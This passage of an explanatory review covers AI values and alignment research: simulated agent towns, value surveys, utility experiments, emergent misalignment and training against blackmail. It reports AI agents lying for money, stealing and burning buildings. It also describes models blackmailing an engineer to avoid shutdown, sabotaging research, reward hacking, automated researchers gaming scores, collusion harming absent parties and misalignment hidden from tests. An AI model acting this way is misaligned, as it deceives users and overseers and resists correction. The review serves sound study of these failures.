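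The prompt described the task as a "public goods game", a standard exercise in economics courses, where the textbook answer for a selfish player is to contribute nothing. A model might give that answer because it recognises the exercise, and behave differently in a real joint project. When the researchers presented the game as a story to Llama 3.3 and o1-mini, the contrast between cooperation and defection largely remained. This weakens the objection, though a model could recognise the structure of the game without its name.

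Human players punished one another more often than they rewarded one another, by about 5 to 3. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished. In this game, a punishment costs the punisher 1 token and takes 3 from the target, while a reward costs the giver 1 and gives the recipient 1, so a group that only rewards has little to deter a determined free rider.

### Five simulated towns

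For the most ambitious of these experiments, researchers at the company Emergence AI built simulated towns in 2026 and gave the agents no single game to win. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five of these towns, each with ten agents that ran continuously for up to 15 days. The towns had more than 40 places to visit, including a town hall, a library and a police station. The agents had jobs, diaries, live news and more than 120 tools. They had to earn energy to survive, and they could pass laws with 70% of the vote. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the software still let agents punch, steal and burn down buildings.

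All five towns had the same roles, rules and starting conditions. Only the models differed. The company's own account, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, gives these totals:

| Model running the agents | Crimes | Survivors (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| A mixture of all four | 352 | 3 |

The Grok town collapsed in about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents were almost entirely law-abiding, but they neglected survival tasks and all died within a week, so their low crime rate did not mean their society was successful.

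Fortune (2026) described the Claude town as a largely stable democracy with zero crime. The crime count covered only punches, thefts and arson, so it missed dishonesty. When Akkil and colleagues checked what agents said against the town's accounts, they confirmed more deception in the Claude town than in any other. In 18 cases, agents begged for credits by claiming to have none left when they still had some. The agents also approved nearly everything they voted on, with 98% of 332 votes in favour.

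The mixed town is the most interesting for judging whether good agents improve bad ones or are corrupted by them. Emergence AI reports that Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" there. The crime figures only slightly support this, since the two Claude agents committed three crimes in 8,168 actions. The Grok agents changed much more, and for the better, with crimes making up 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes that Akkil and colleagues attribute to individual agents, and the third committed three.

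There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The total of 237 does not match the company's figure of 352 for the same town. All the figures come from one representative run per town, though the researchers ran each set-up "several times" and say the broad outcome was the same each time. They also chose the models partly for their low cost, so the results do not rank the companies' best models.

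It is unclear whether the towns would pass Anagnou and Salge's tests for having norms of their own. If every Claude town is peaceful and every Grok town collapses, the peace and the violence may come from the models' training rather than from anything the agents worked out together. A researcher could check this by disabling votes and punishments in a Claude town and seeing if the agents stayed peaceful. The towns still come closer than the other experiments to revealing inherited stakes, because the agents had to decide for themselves what mattered beyond staying alive.

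### The model, the payoffs and chance

The choice of model made the largest visible difference in these experiments. Under identical rules, depending on the model, generosity in the donor game rose or fell and the towns survived or collapsed. A finding about one model is therefore weak evidence about another, and companies replace their models every few months.

When Vallinder and Hughes multiplied gifts by 1.5 or 3 instead of 2, each model's cooperation still moved in the same direction as before. Changing what agents could see and do had more effect. When givers could see only the recipient's last gift, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and not at all among Gemini agents. When agents could spend units to destroy one another's units, Claude agents hardly ever did so and ended up richer on average, but Gemini agents did so in 14% of their meetings and ended up much poorer. Designers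 therefore can't assume that a mechanism that helps one group of agents will help another.

All these payoffs counted only the agents. Nobody outside the donor game lost anything when the players were generous to each other, and no humans lived in the towns. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, included an outsider and found that agents working on separate tasks often did one another favours without being told to, and that these favours often harmed an absent party. Vallinder and Hughes leave open how to produce agents that cooperate when it benefits society but refuse to collude against people.

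The role of chance is hard to measure in the experiments that researchers repeated only a few times. GPT-4o's cooperation declined in all five runs of the donor game, but by the usual 95% bound, this result is still compatible with a process in which cooperation would not decline in up to 45% of runs.

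## Surveys comparing models' moral judgements with people's

In the experiments with groups, the choice of model made the largest visible difference, so it helps to know what moral views a model has learned before it interacts with others. Researchers usually try to find out by giving models a questionnaire that people have already answered. A common choice is the World Values Survey, whose interviewers ask representative samples of adults in dozens of countries about topics such as God, family, corruption and trust.

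### Measuring the distance

Suppose a question asks how important religion is, with four possible answers from "not at all" to "very". The researcher places the answers at equal steps from 0 to 1, so they sit at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. In a certain country, 10% of people choose the first answer, 20% the second, 30% the third and 40% the last. If a model answers "not at all", its average distance from these people is

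0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1 ≈ 0.67.

If the model instead gives the third answer, "rather important", the distance falls to about 0.27. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of measure for questions with ordered answers.

In the example, the smallest distance possible for a single answer is 0.27, because the people disagree with one another. An average distance of 0.3 across many questions therefore doesn't mean that a model is wrong 30% of the time.

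Close agreement between a model's moral judgements and people's isn't always good, because the people's own values may be wrong. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) therefore checks models' survey answers for violations of human rights as well as for closeness to Western values.

### Delphi, a machine trained on moral verdicts

Delphi, which its developers presented in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), was an early and much-discussed attempt to teach a machine morality from examples. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), Delphi's developers trained a language model on 1.7 million examples of people's judgements about everyday situations, compiled from five existing collections. Anyone could then type an action into a website and receive a verdict.

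Many of Delphi's verdicts were sensible. For example, it rated running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. Others were harder to explain. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi rated "becoming a robot" as bad but "becoming a cyborg" as acceptable. Presumably few of the people behind the examples had considered either.

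The developers described Delphi as a model of what people think, not of what is right. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) replies that a program that gives moral judgements cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms. This is a good objection, because someone who reads in a poll that 80% of people disapprove of something can still side with the other 20%, but a website that answers "It's wrong" does not mention them. The problem is again the gap between "is" and "ought", which a larger or more diverse set of examples would not close.

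Millions of people were already using chatbots to help them make decisions when Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) published the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. People seem fairly willing to trust such advice. In one experiment, participants put moral questions to Delphi through either a humanlike robot or a web page, and gave both versions high scores for moral competence. But Delphi had learned to give answers that people approve of, so the high scores are weak evidence that its answers were right.

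### Whose values the first chatbots had

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, objected to comparing language models with "humans" in general. They put World Values Survey questions to OpenAI's GPT, sampled 1,000 responses to each, and compared them with answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia and Pakistan. Across the 49 nations with the necessary data, the more a nation's culture differed from that of the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled its people's (a correlation of −0.70).

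Atari and colleagues call this a bias towards "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) populations. The most likely cause is the training text, because people who are offline write little of it. The paper cites a United Nations estimate that about 3.6 billion people had no internet access in 2023.

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) used ten survey questions to place five GPT models on a map of 107 countries and territories. One axis runs from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on self-expression, which includes tolerance of foreigners and of different sexual orientations. The other runs from traditional to secular values. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

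### Whether newer models still lean west

More recent studies show the same lean. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) collected 332,640 answers from ten models to 63 survey questions in 11 languages. The answers were biased towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, wherever the models came from. On most topics the answers were fairly neutral, but on some, such as social tolerance, they were progressive.

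In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the map exercise with twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten, including four Chinese models, were all on the self-expression side. But most of the twelve were small or old, and the exact positions were unreliable. Changing only the tone of the instructions, from neutral to friendly or combative, moved one model 2.4 units, as far as some countries are from each other.

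Nguyen and Ahmad also calculated how much each model's answers varied with wording and chance. In 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, this variation was larger than the differences between models. That is a good reason to distrust claims that one company's model is more Western than another's. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the lean that the models share, because a value common to all of them doesn't add to the differences between them.

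Surveys might also miss the advice models give people in practice. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, framed for users from ten countries. Two other models scored the 840 replies from 1 (putting family and community first) to 5 (putting the individual first). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers. For Nigeria, the gap was 1.85 points.

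These gaps deserve little weight because the survey baseline may rest on the wrong questions. The study lists question 75 as measuring attitudes to gender roles and question 45 as measuring attitudes to divorce. Wedgwood and colleagues, who use the same wave of the survey, class question 75 under trust in institutions and question 45 under traditional authority. Even with the right questions, a score of 4 from a model acting as judge may not mean the same as a 4 on a rescaled survey.

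### Changing the language or naming the country

If a model learned Western values from English text, asking it in Arabic might bring out Arab ones. Wedgwood and colleagues tested this on four models with 101 survey questions, seven languages and 13 countries. They compared it with three other approaches: telling the model where the user comes from, telling it to answer as if it came from there, and asking it to predict how somebody from there would answer. The table shows how much closer, on average, each approach brought the models' answers to people's than asking the plain question in English did. A negative number means the answers moved further away.

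| Model | Local language only | User's country named | Answer as a local | Predict a local's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The distances started between 0.31 and 0.37. Changing only the language achieved almost nothing and made three of the four models slightly worse. Asking GPT-5.4 for a prediction cut its distance by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Gemini did slightly better, but it gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction questions.

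Models' answers change with the language used, but they don't reliably move closer to the views of the people who speak it. With the user's country held constant, Jeripity Venkata found that Claude's advice was slightly more collectivist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was slightly more individualist and GPT-5.4's did not change significantly. This comparison doesn't depend on the doubtful baseline. *Clash of Languages* (2026) grouped languages by how they shifted models' political answers and compared the groups with a well-known division of the world into civilisations. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance, the typical match was 0.03.

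Naming a culture works better, but not for every country. Tao and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o to answer as somebody born and living in a given country reduced its average distance from people's answers on the map from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan, but rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland, where the model's default answers had been almost exactly right. For 29% of countries and territories, the answers got worse or did not improve. *LLMs and Cultural Values* found that naming the culture helped more than changing the language, and that doing both was no better than naming the culture in English.

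Wedgwood and colleagues' results suggest why. The models improved most on religion, and for countries such as Jordan, Egypt and India, whose values obviously differ from Anglophone ones. They improved little or not at all for Britain, Canada and the United States, and did badly on trust in institutions. They seem to capture the broad outline of a foreign culture, roughly what an outsider would have read about it, and to overshoot when only a small correction is needed.

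Models built for one region don't automatically match people there better. When asked to predict Arab respondents' answers, the Arabic model Jais moved slightly away from them, while all four general models moved closer. But Jais is much smaller than the other models, so this is not a fair test of what local training could achieve.

### The price of a life

A Western lean is at least a set of values that many people hold. Other studies report patterns that hardly anyone would defend.

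Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Each model had to reply "A" or "B", and the researchers swapped the order to cancel any bias towards the first option. If a model prefers x to y and y to z, it should also prefer x to z. The largest models broke this rule in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples, so the researchers could place the outcomes on a single scale of value, or utility, for each of these models.

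To compare lives in different countries, the researchers varied the number of lives, N, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b.

The logarithm makes each extra life add less than the one before. Suppose two countries have the same a, and the second has a higher b. The model is then indifferent between N₁ lives in the first country and N₂ in the second when

N₁ / N₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁) / a).

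If a is 1 and the two values of b differ by 2.3, one life in the second country is worth about ten in the first. If they differ by 1.4, it is worth about four. Fairly small differences in utility can therefore produce surprisingly large exchange rates between lives.

For GPT-4o, the calculation implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. The model also placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny favouring any nationality if asked outright, and they regard the forced choices as evidence of values that don't show in its ordinary answers. More reassuringly, they also found that larger models were generally more averse to outcomes that would give an AI power through physical force.

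Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of countries with one change, a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. GPT-4o chose the middle option in every comparison between the 11 countries. When they removed that option, unequal preferences came back.

This is a serious objection to saying that GPT-4o "values" an American life at a tenth of a Japanese one, but it doesn't make the forced choices meaningless. A chatbot can decline to rank nationalities, but a program that has to send the only rescue plane to one of two disasters must choose, and a slight preference could then decide who lives. It is unclear whether such a program would show the same preference. In a comment quoted in the forum discussion *Frontier LLM Race/Sex Exchange Rates*, Mazeika said that letting models reason before they choose brings the exchange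 rates much closer to 1.

### How much depends on the question

Khan and colleagues doubt that surveys measure stable values. They gave five leading models 180 opinion questions and changed only the presentation, for instance by listing the answers in reverse order or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

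Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested more directly how stable models' utilities are. They asked five models to compare 50 outcomes and let them reason first. The models made these comparisons either in answer to a standalone question or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

The models' rankings of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, and they still placed saved lives above money and money above debt. The exchange rates were much less stable. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for none of them when it had no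 task or was writing news or a Reddit post.

Both results can be true of the same model. Its large preferences are stable enough to predict, while the finer ones, including how it weighs one group's lives against another's, depend on the task it is doing. A developer who tests a model in one setting therefore learns little about its finer preferences in the next. Most earlier studies used the plain question, which was one of the more unusual settings.

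The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* applies a similar forced-choice method to 2026 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, and ranks people, companies and countries instead of lives. It turns off the models' extended reasoning, so it measures quick choices, and it leaves out cases in which a model refuses to choose.

### Doing nothing, and favouring other models

People tend to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than the same harm caused by doing nothing. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung and colleagues reported that the models they tested showed this bias more strongly than people did in moral dilemmas. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" whatever the question, so the same model may say no to both "Should I report my colleague's fraud?" and "Should I keep quiet about it?" The models were more altruistic than people in problems that set self-interest against the common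 good.

The models' inconsistency is worse than their caution. A person might sincerely believe that it is usually better not to interfere, but nobody can defend giving opposite advice about the same choice because the question was worded the other way round.

Laurito and colleagues found that models favour machine-written text more than people do. No survey would have revealed this, because a model might well respond that it judges every text on its merits. If the machine-written versions had simply been better, the human raters would presumably have chosen them just as often.

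Agreement with people can also be a fault. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models share a human bias towards blaming driverless cars. A survey that measured only how closely models' judgements match people's would count this shared bias as a success.

### Knowing what people approve of

A model can predict what a culture approves of without giving that answer as its own. GPT-5.4's answers were much closer to the views of people in a country when it predicted what someone from that country would say than when it was only told that the user came from there. That may be the right behaviour, because a doctor in Cairo who asks for medical advice isn't asking the model to adopt the average Egyptian's opinions.

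Models' knowledge of people's moral values also has gaps. In a study that collected 103,680 responses, models estimated how much people in different countries care about various moral matters. They consistently overestimated the concerns of people in Western countries, according to PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*. A model with this fault could misjudge local values even when trying to respect them.

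Questionnaires do not test whether models act on what they know about people's moral judgements. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that they focused mainly on whether models match human judgements in carefully chosen scenarios. Tao and colleagues point out that people's answers to the World Values Survey are known to correlate with their behaviour, but that the same cannot be assumed of a model's answers. Mazeika and colleagues went slightly further than a questionnaire by asking open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, though these still test what models say rather than what they do. The largest models named the option they had ranked highest just over 60% of the time.

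People also fail to live up to what they say, as the young children in Boston did, and researchers learned this only because the children had real stickers to give away. For models, the simulated towns are closer to that kind of test than any survey is. Some agents in the Claude town lied to get money, although Claude would very probably have disapproved of this in a questionnaire.

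## Training experiments on how learned values carry over to new situations

If a model condemns lying in a questionnaire and then lies for money in a simulated town, what it learned about honesty has not carried over to the town. Developers can't prevent this by training on every situation, because they can cover only a finite number, and many different dispositions fit all those they cover.

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on a thousand conversations in which a user asks for help with something harmful, such as blackmailing a neighbour, and the chatbot learns to refuse every time. It may have learned not to harm people, or only to refuse harmful requests, and either would produce the same thousand refusals. A company then gives the chatbot an email account and a goal, and the chatbot finds a message revealing that the manager who plans to replace it is having an affair. What it learned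 would rule out blackmailing the manager only if it had learned not to harm people, because nobody has made a harmful request for it to refuse.

Unlike the rival explanations of Ann's tea, these dispositions lead to different behaviour in some situations, so the developer could distinguish between them by adding the right case to the training. But there are too many cases to add. Suppose training settles what the model does in all but 20 situations, each of which allows two responses. Then 2²⁰ complete dispositions, more than a million, fit the training equally well. Which one the model acquires depends on what it had already learned and how the training works.

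### Insecure code and hostile advice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered that fine-tuning models on code with security flaws can make them behave badly in unrelated situations. The discovery was accidental, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). The training data had nothing to do with violence or how to treat people, yet the fine-tuned GPT-4o told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Researchers call this spread of bad behavior emergent misalignment.

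*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so training on code is not enough to cause it. Fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational did not have the effect either, even though those models also learned to write flawed code. Flaws in a lesson serve the user, but flaws hidden in ordinary work harm someone who trusted the programmer, so a general disposition to harm users would explain only the hidden flaws.

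Other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment by training models on wrong advice about various subjects, and even on examples that each look harmless, such as statements of aesthetic preference. A developer therefore can't rule it out by reading the examples one at a time.

The effect is harder to measure than to produce. Most studies use between a handful and about fifty questions and have another language model judge the answers, so the measured rates depend heavily on the questions and the judge. Domingues and colleagues built a larger test, with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect and left out any test item too close to the training subject. For instance, they did not count how a model trained on insecure code answered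 requests for malware.

For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. These models showed almost no increase in misbehaviour, so neither the test questions nor fine-tuning in general could explain the effect. They also found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could misbehave in very different ways. In earlier work they cite, training on insecure code tended to make models seek control and violate privacy, while training on wrong advice made them recommend directly harmful things. Each model had only one training run per dataset, so chance may account for some of the differences.

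Researchers disagree about why the misbehaviour spreads. One explanation is that models learn many characters from human writing, including villains, and that fine-tuning on bad conduct strengthens a villainous character the model had already learned. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) offers some support. It examined attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between words. Three of the five heads ranked highest for misalignment were in the same places after each of several different narrow fine-tunings. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* objects to explanations that treat models like people, and looks instead at how closely the training data resembles what the model already represents.

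On either account, much depends on the model's state before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict how well aligned a fine-tuned model's answer to a question would be from the original model's internal activity on that question. They also varied the learning schedule but found no model that had learned the narrow task equally well with less of the wider misbehaviour.

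### Cheating that spreads

Models can develop wider misbehaviour from learning to exploit flawed rewards, as well as from bad examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported this in one model in November 2025. Domingues and colleagues list it among cases of emergent misalignment from reinforcement learning, and note that it arose in production training, the kind a company uses for its products. Another team produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on examples of such exploits in harmless tasks.

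Suppose an agent is rewarded whenever its program passes a set of checks, and it finds a way to pass them without doing the work. It might learn to take that shortcut in programming tasks. It might also learn something more general, to get the score regardless of what people wanted, which fits the same rewards and would affect everything else it does. Designers have accidentally made flawed rewards at least since the boat in CoastRunners, so a company could cause this kind of misalignment without intending to teach anything bad.

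### Advice that changed what a model did

Training can also spread good behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) started from Anthropic's tests of models in fictional dilemmas, where models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools, much like the thousand refusals above. Kutasov and colleagues think that in an unfamiliar setting the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in fiction often do. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name.

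The researchers then gave different kinds of extra training to Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training data is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in dilemmas like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
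| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of these reasoned answers | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data differed greatly from the tests. In it, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model replied with careful advice. The model had no tools and nothing of its own to lose. In the tests, the model itself could send the blackmail email. Even so, training on 3 million tokens of advice was as effective as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas that closely resembled the tests.

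Another experiment trained on documents instead of conversations. Some discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Others were stories about AIs that behaved admirably, many of them set in ordinary difficult conversations and none written to address blackmail. Training on a large, well-constructed set of both reduced the blackmail rate in the test from 65% to 19%. Similar gains from constitutional documents lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, but that round rewarded harmless behaviour, so it doesn't show that the gains would last through training for some other purpose.

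Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, also report good transfer in work at OpenAI. They rewarded traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations and found improvements on dozens of tests, including in areas the training did not cover. OpenAI did not release its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, built their own. They reproduced the main results on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results on others. They suspect that their data was not good enough for the newer models, or that those models had less room to improve.

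### Why practising for the test did not help elsewhere

Training on dilemmas similar to the tests lowered the rate of misbehaviour on those tests, but not in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did better on an older version of these audits than the models trained on test-like dilemmas, including the one trained on 85 million tokens.

A narrow disposition can explain this. All the test-like dilemmas gave the AI a strong goal and a tempting, unethical way to achieve it. A model could learn to refuse the unethical option whenever it encounters that structure. It would then score very well on the blackmail test, but it might still deceive a user in a long conversation with no obvious temptation. The advice covered many parts of the constitution and did not share that structure, so this habit alone would not have been enough to produce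 it.

Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on test-like dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments, but it is consistent with their results.

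Training a model for a test also makes the test less informative. A low blackmail rate before the training would have been some evidence that the model behaves well under temptation generally, but afterwards it mostly shows that the training worked. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

### Ten faults and a hidden test

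In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner designed their experiment to avoid this problem. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, power seeking and agreeing with users' mistakes. For each fault, the agents received scores on three to five tests. The researchers kept a further test hidden from the agents.

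Each score was the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one that the method closed. The researchers combined the scores by multiplying them and taking the corresponding root, which gives the geometric mean. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, its ordinary average is 53%, but its geometric mean is

(0.8 × 0.8 × 0)^(1/3) = 0.

A method therefore had to improve every test to score at all, and a narrow fix for one of them earned nothing.

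For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on the hidden test, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not generalise. Each added test rules out some of the narrow dispositions that would pass the others.

Some of the hidden tests, however, were fairly similar to the practice tests. The power-seeking test used new games, but they came from the same collection as the practice games. Each method had only about 30 minutes of training, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would last through extensive training on other tasks. The agents' methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, but the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each fault.

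The agents also cheated sometimes. The researchers caught 39 cases among 1,601 methods, mostly agents rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of these cases produced a reported result. For faults that nobody can yet measure, no hidden test would exist to expose a bad method. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could then convince people that a dangerously misaligned system is safe, even if the agents were not trying to sabotage the research.

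### Do reasons carry over better than examples?

The best evidence that reasons help is the drop from 15% to 3% in Kutasov's experiment. Both sets of training answers showed good conduct in the same kind of dilemma, but the more effective set explained why. A model shown only refusals to blackmail could learn just to avoid traps, whereas the explanation that blackmail violates privacy and subverts a legitimate decision also applies where there is no trap.

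But the explanations have to be good. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, even though the data still consisted of advice about dilemmas. The breadth of the advice may also explain some of its success. Kutasov and colleagues say that teaching principles and demonstrating good conduct together seems to work best, but that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

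Examples without stated reasons can also carry over very widely, as the insecure code did. The educational control showed that whether the same flaws carried over depended on what they implied about the programmer's purpose. Similarly, the same good conduct carried over better when the answers made its purpose clear. Both results suggest that models may generalise from the motive that best explains the examples, whether or not anyone states it. This is still a hypothesis, and OpenAI's results, which came from rewarding good behaviour, fit it only if the situations were varied enough to make the motive fairly clear.

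A model can also learn principles without fully adopting them. After training on constitutional documents, models answered differently when researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think". The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Still, models that knew the constitution better tended to blackmail less.

Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies the inner workings of models, is less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an overall judgement rather than an experiment with measured rates, but it comes from people who see many attempts that never become papers. It is compatible with Kutasov's results, which include one method that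 carried over well and one that did not.

As with moral rewards, the benefit to people depends on who chooses the values. If a company trained its agents to pursue only its own profits, making that goal carry over better to new situations would make the agents harm outsiders more consistently.

### What tests can establish about untested situations

A varied set of tests can show that one training method works better than another, but success on the tests is much weaker evidence of how a model will behave in situations unlike them. In Kutasov and colleagues' best result, Claude Opus 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of these tests, but they do not take that as a guarantee of its safety elsewhere.

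Rare failures are hard to find even when the tests resemble real use. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000. A developer who tests 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing the failure (0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.905). If people have a million conversations a day with the model, the failure will happen about ten times a day.

More tests of the same kind won't reveal a failure that depends on something the tests never include. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which attempts to repair emergent misalignment only hid it. The repaired models passed the standard tests but misbehaved again when a prompt contained a certain cue. Long tasks can also expose failures that short tests miss, because they put a model in circumstances that don't arise in short tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model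 that failed during internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures.

Researchers can also look for a disposition before it shows up in behaviour. They can read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning. They can also examine the model's internal activity, as Zhang and colleagues did to predict which answers would go wrong. This method might give a warning before harm occurs, but someone must still think of the situation and supply the question in advance.

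## What has been seen in systems in use

A system in use meets situations that nobody thought to test. People have real money or privacy at stake, and thousands of copies of the system may run at once. But observers usually lack a comparison. A researcher in a laboratory can run the same group of agents twice and change one thing, whereas a public website can't be rerun, and its models, users and rules all change together. It is also often unclear who or what wrote a given message.

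Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that imitated a teenager, is an early example. Microsoft tested it on varied groups of users before releasing it on Twitter in March 2016, but some users then set out to make it abusive. Within a day Tay was posting racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Some of the worst messages were sentences that users had asked Tay to repeat, so it is hard to say how much it had learned. Its behaviour did follow human examples, but many came from the users who tried hardest to corrupt it.

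### Pricing software at petrol stations

Calvano's pricing simulation used a formula to represent buyers. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where the buyers are real drivers. Software that sets fuel prices became widely available there in 2017, and the study measured its effect on stations' margins (the pump price minus the wholesale price).

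The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they searched detailed price records for stations whose pricing habits had changed abruptly, such as how often they adjusted their prices. Most of these changes happened around the time the software became widely available.

Stations that buy software may also differ from those that don't. A station whose rival is struggling might both raise its prices and invest in software, which would make the software appear to have caused the increase. To address this, the researchers used decisions by the brands' headquarters. When a chain adopts the software nationally, each of its stations becomes more likely to adopt it, regardless of local conditions. If margins rise at stations whose headquarters adopted the software, a local cause is less likely.

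A 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues found that adopting algorithmic pricing software raised margins only at petrol stations with a local competitor. Where there were exactly two stations, it found no change in margins when one adopted the software and a 28% rise when both did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, for example, a 28% rise would add about €1.10 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

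This pattern counts against some innocent explanations. If the software had raised margins by predicting demand better, a station with no competitor should have gained too, as should a station that adopted the software when its competitors did not. Margins rose gradually, which might mean that the programs were learning. But according to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), the rise took a couple of years, while simulated programs needed the equivalent of dozens of years. Either the simulations are a poor guide to real software or something else contributed to the rise.

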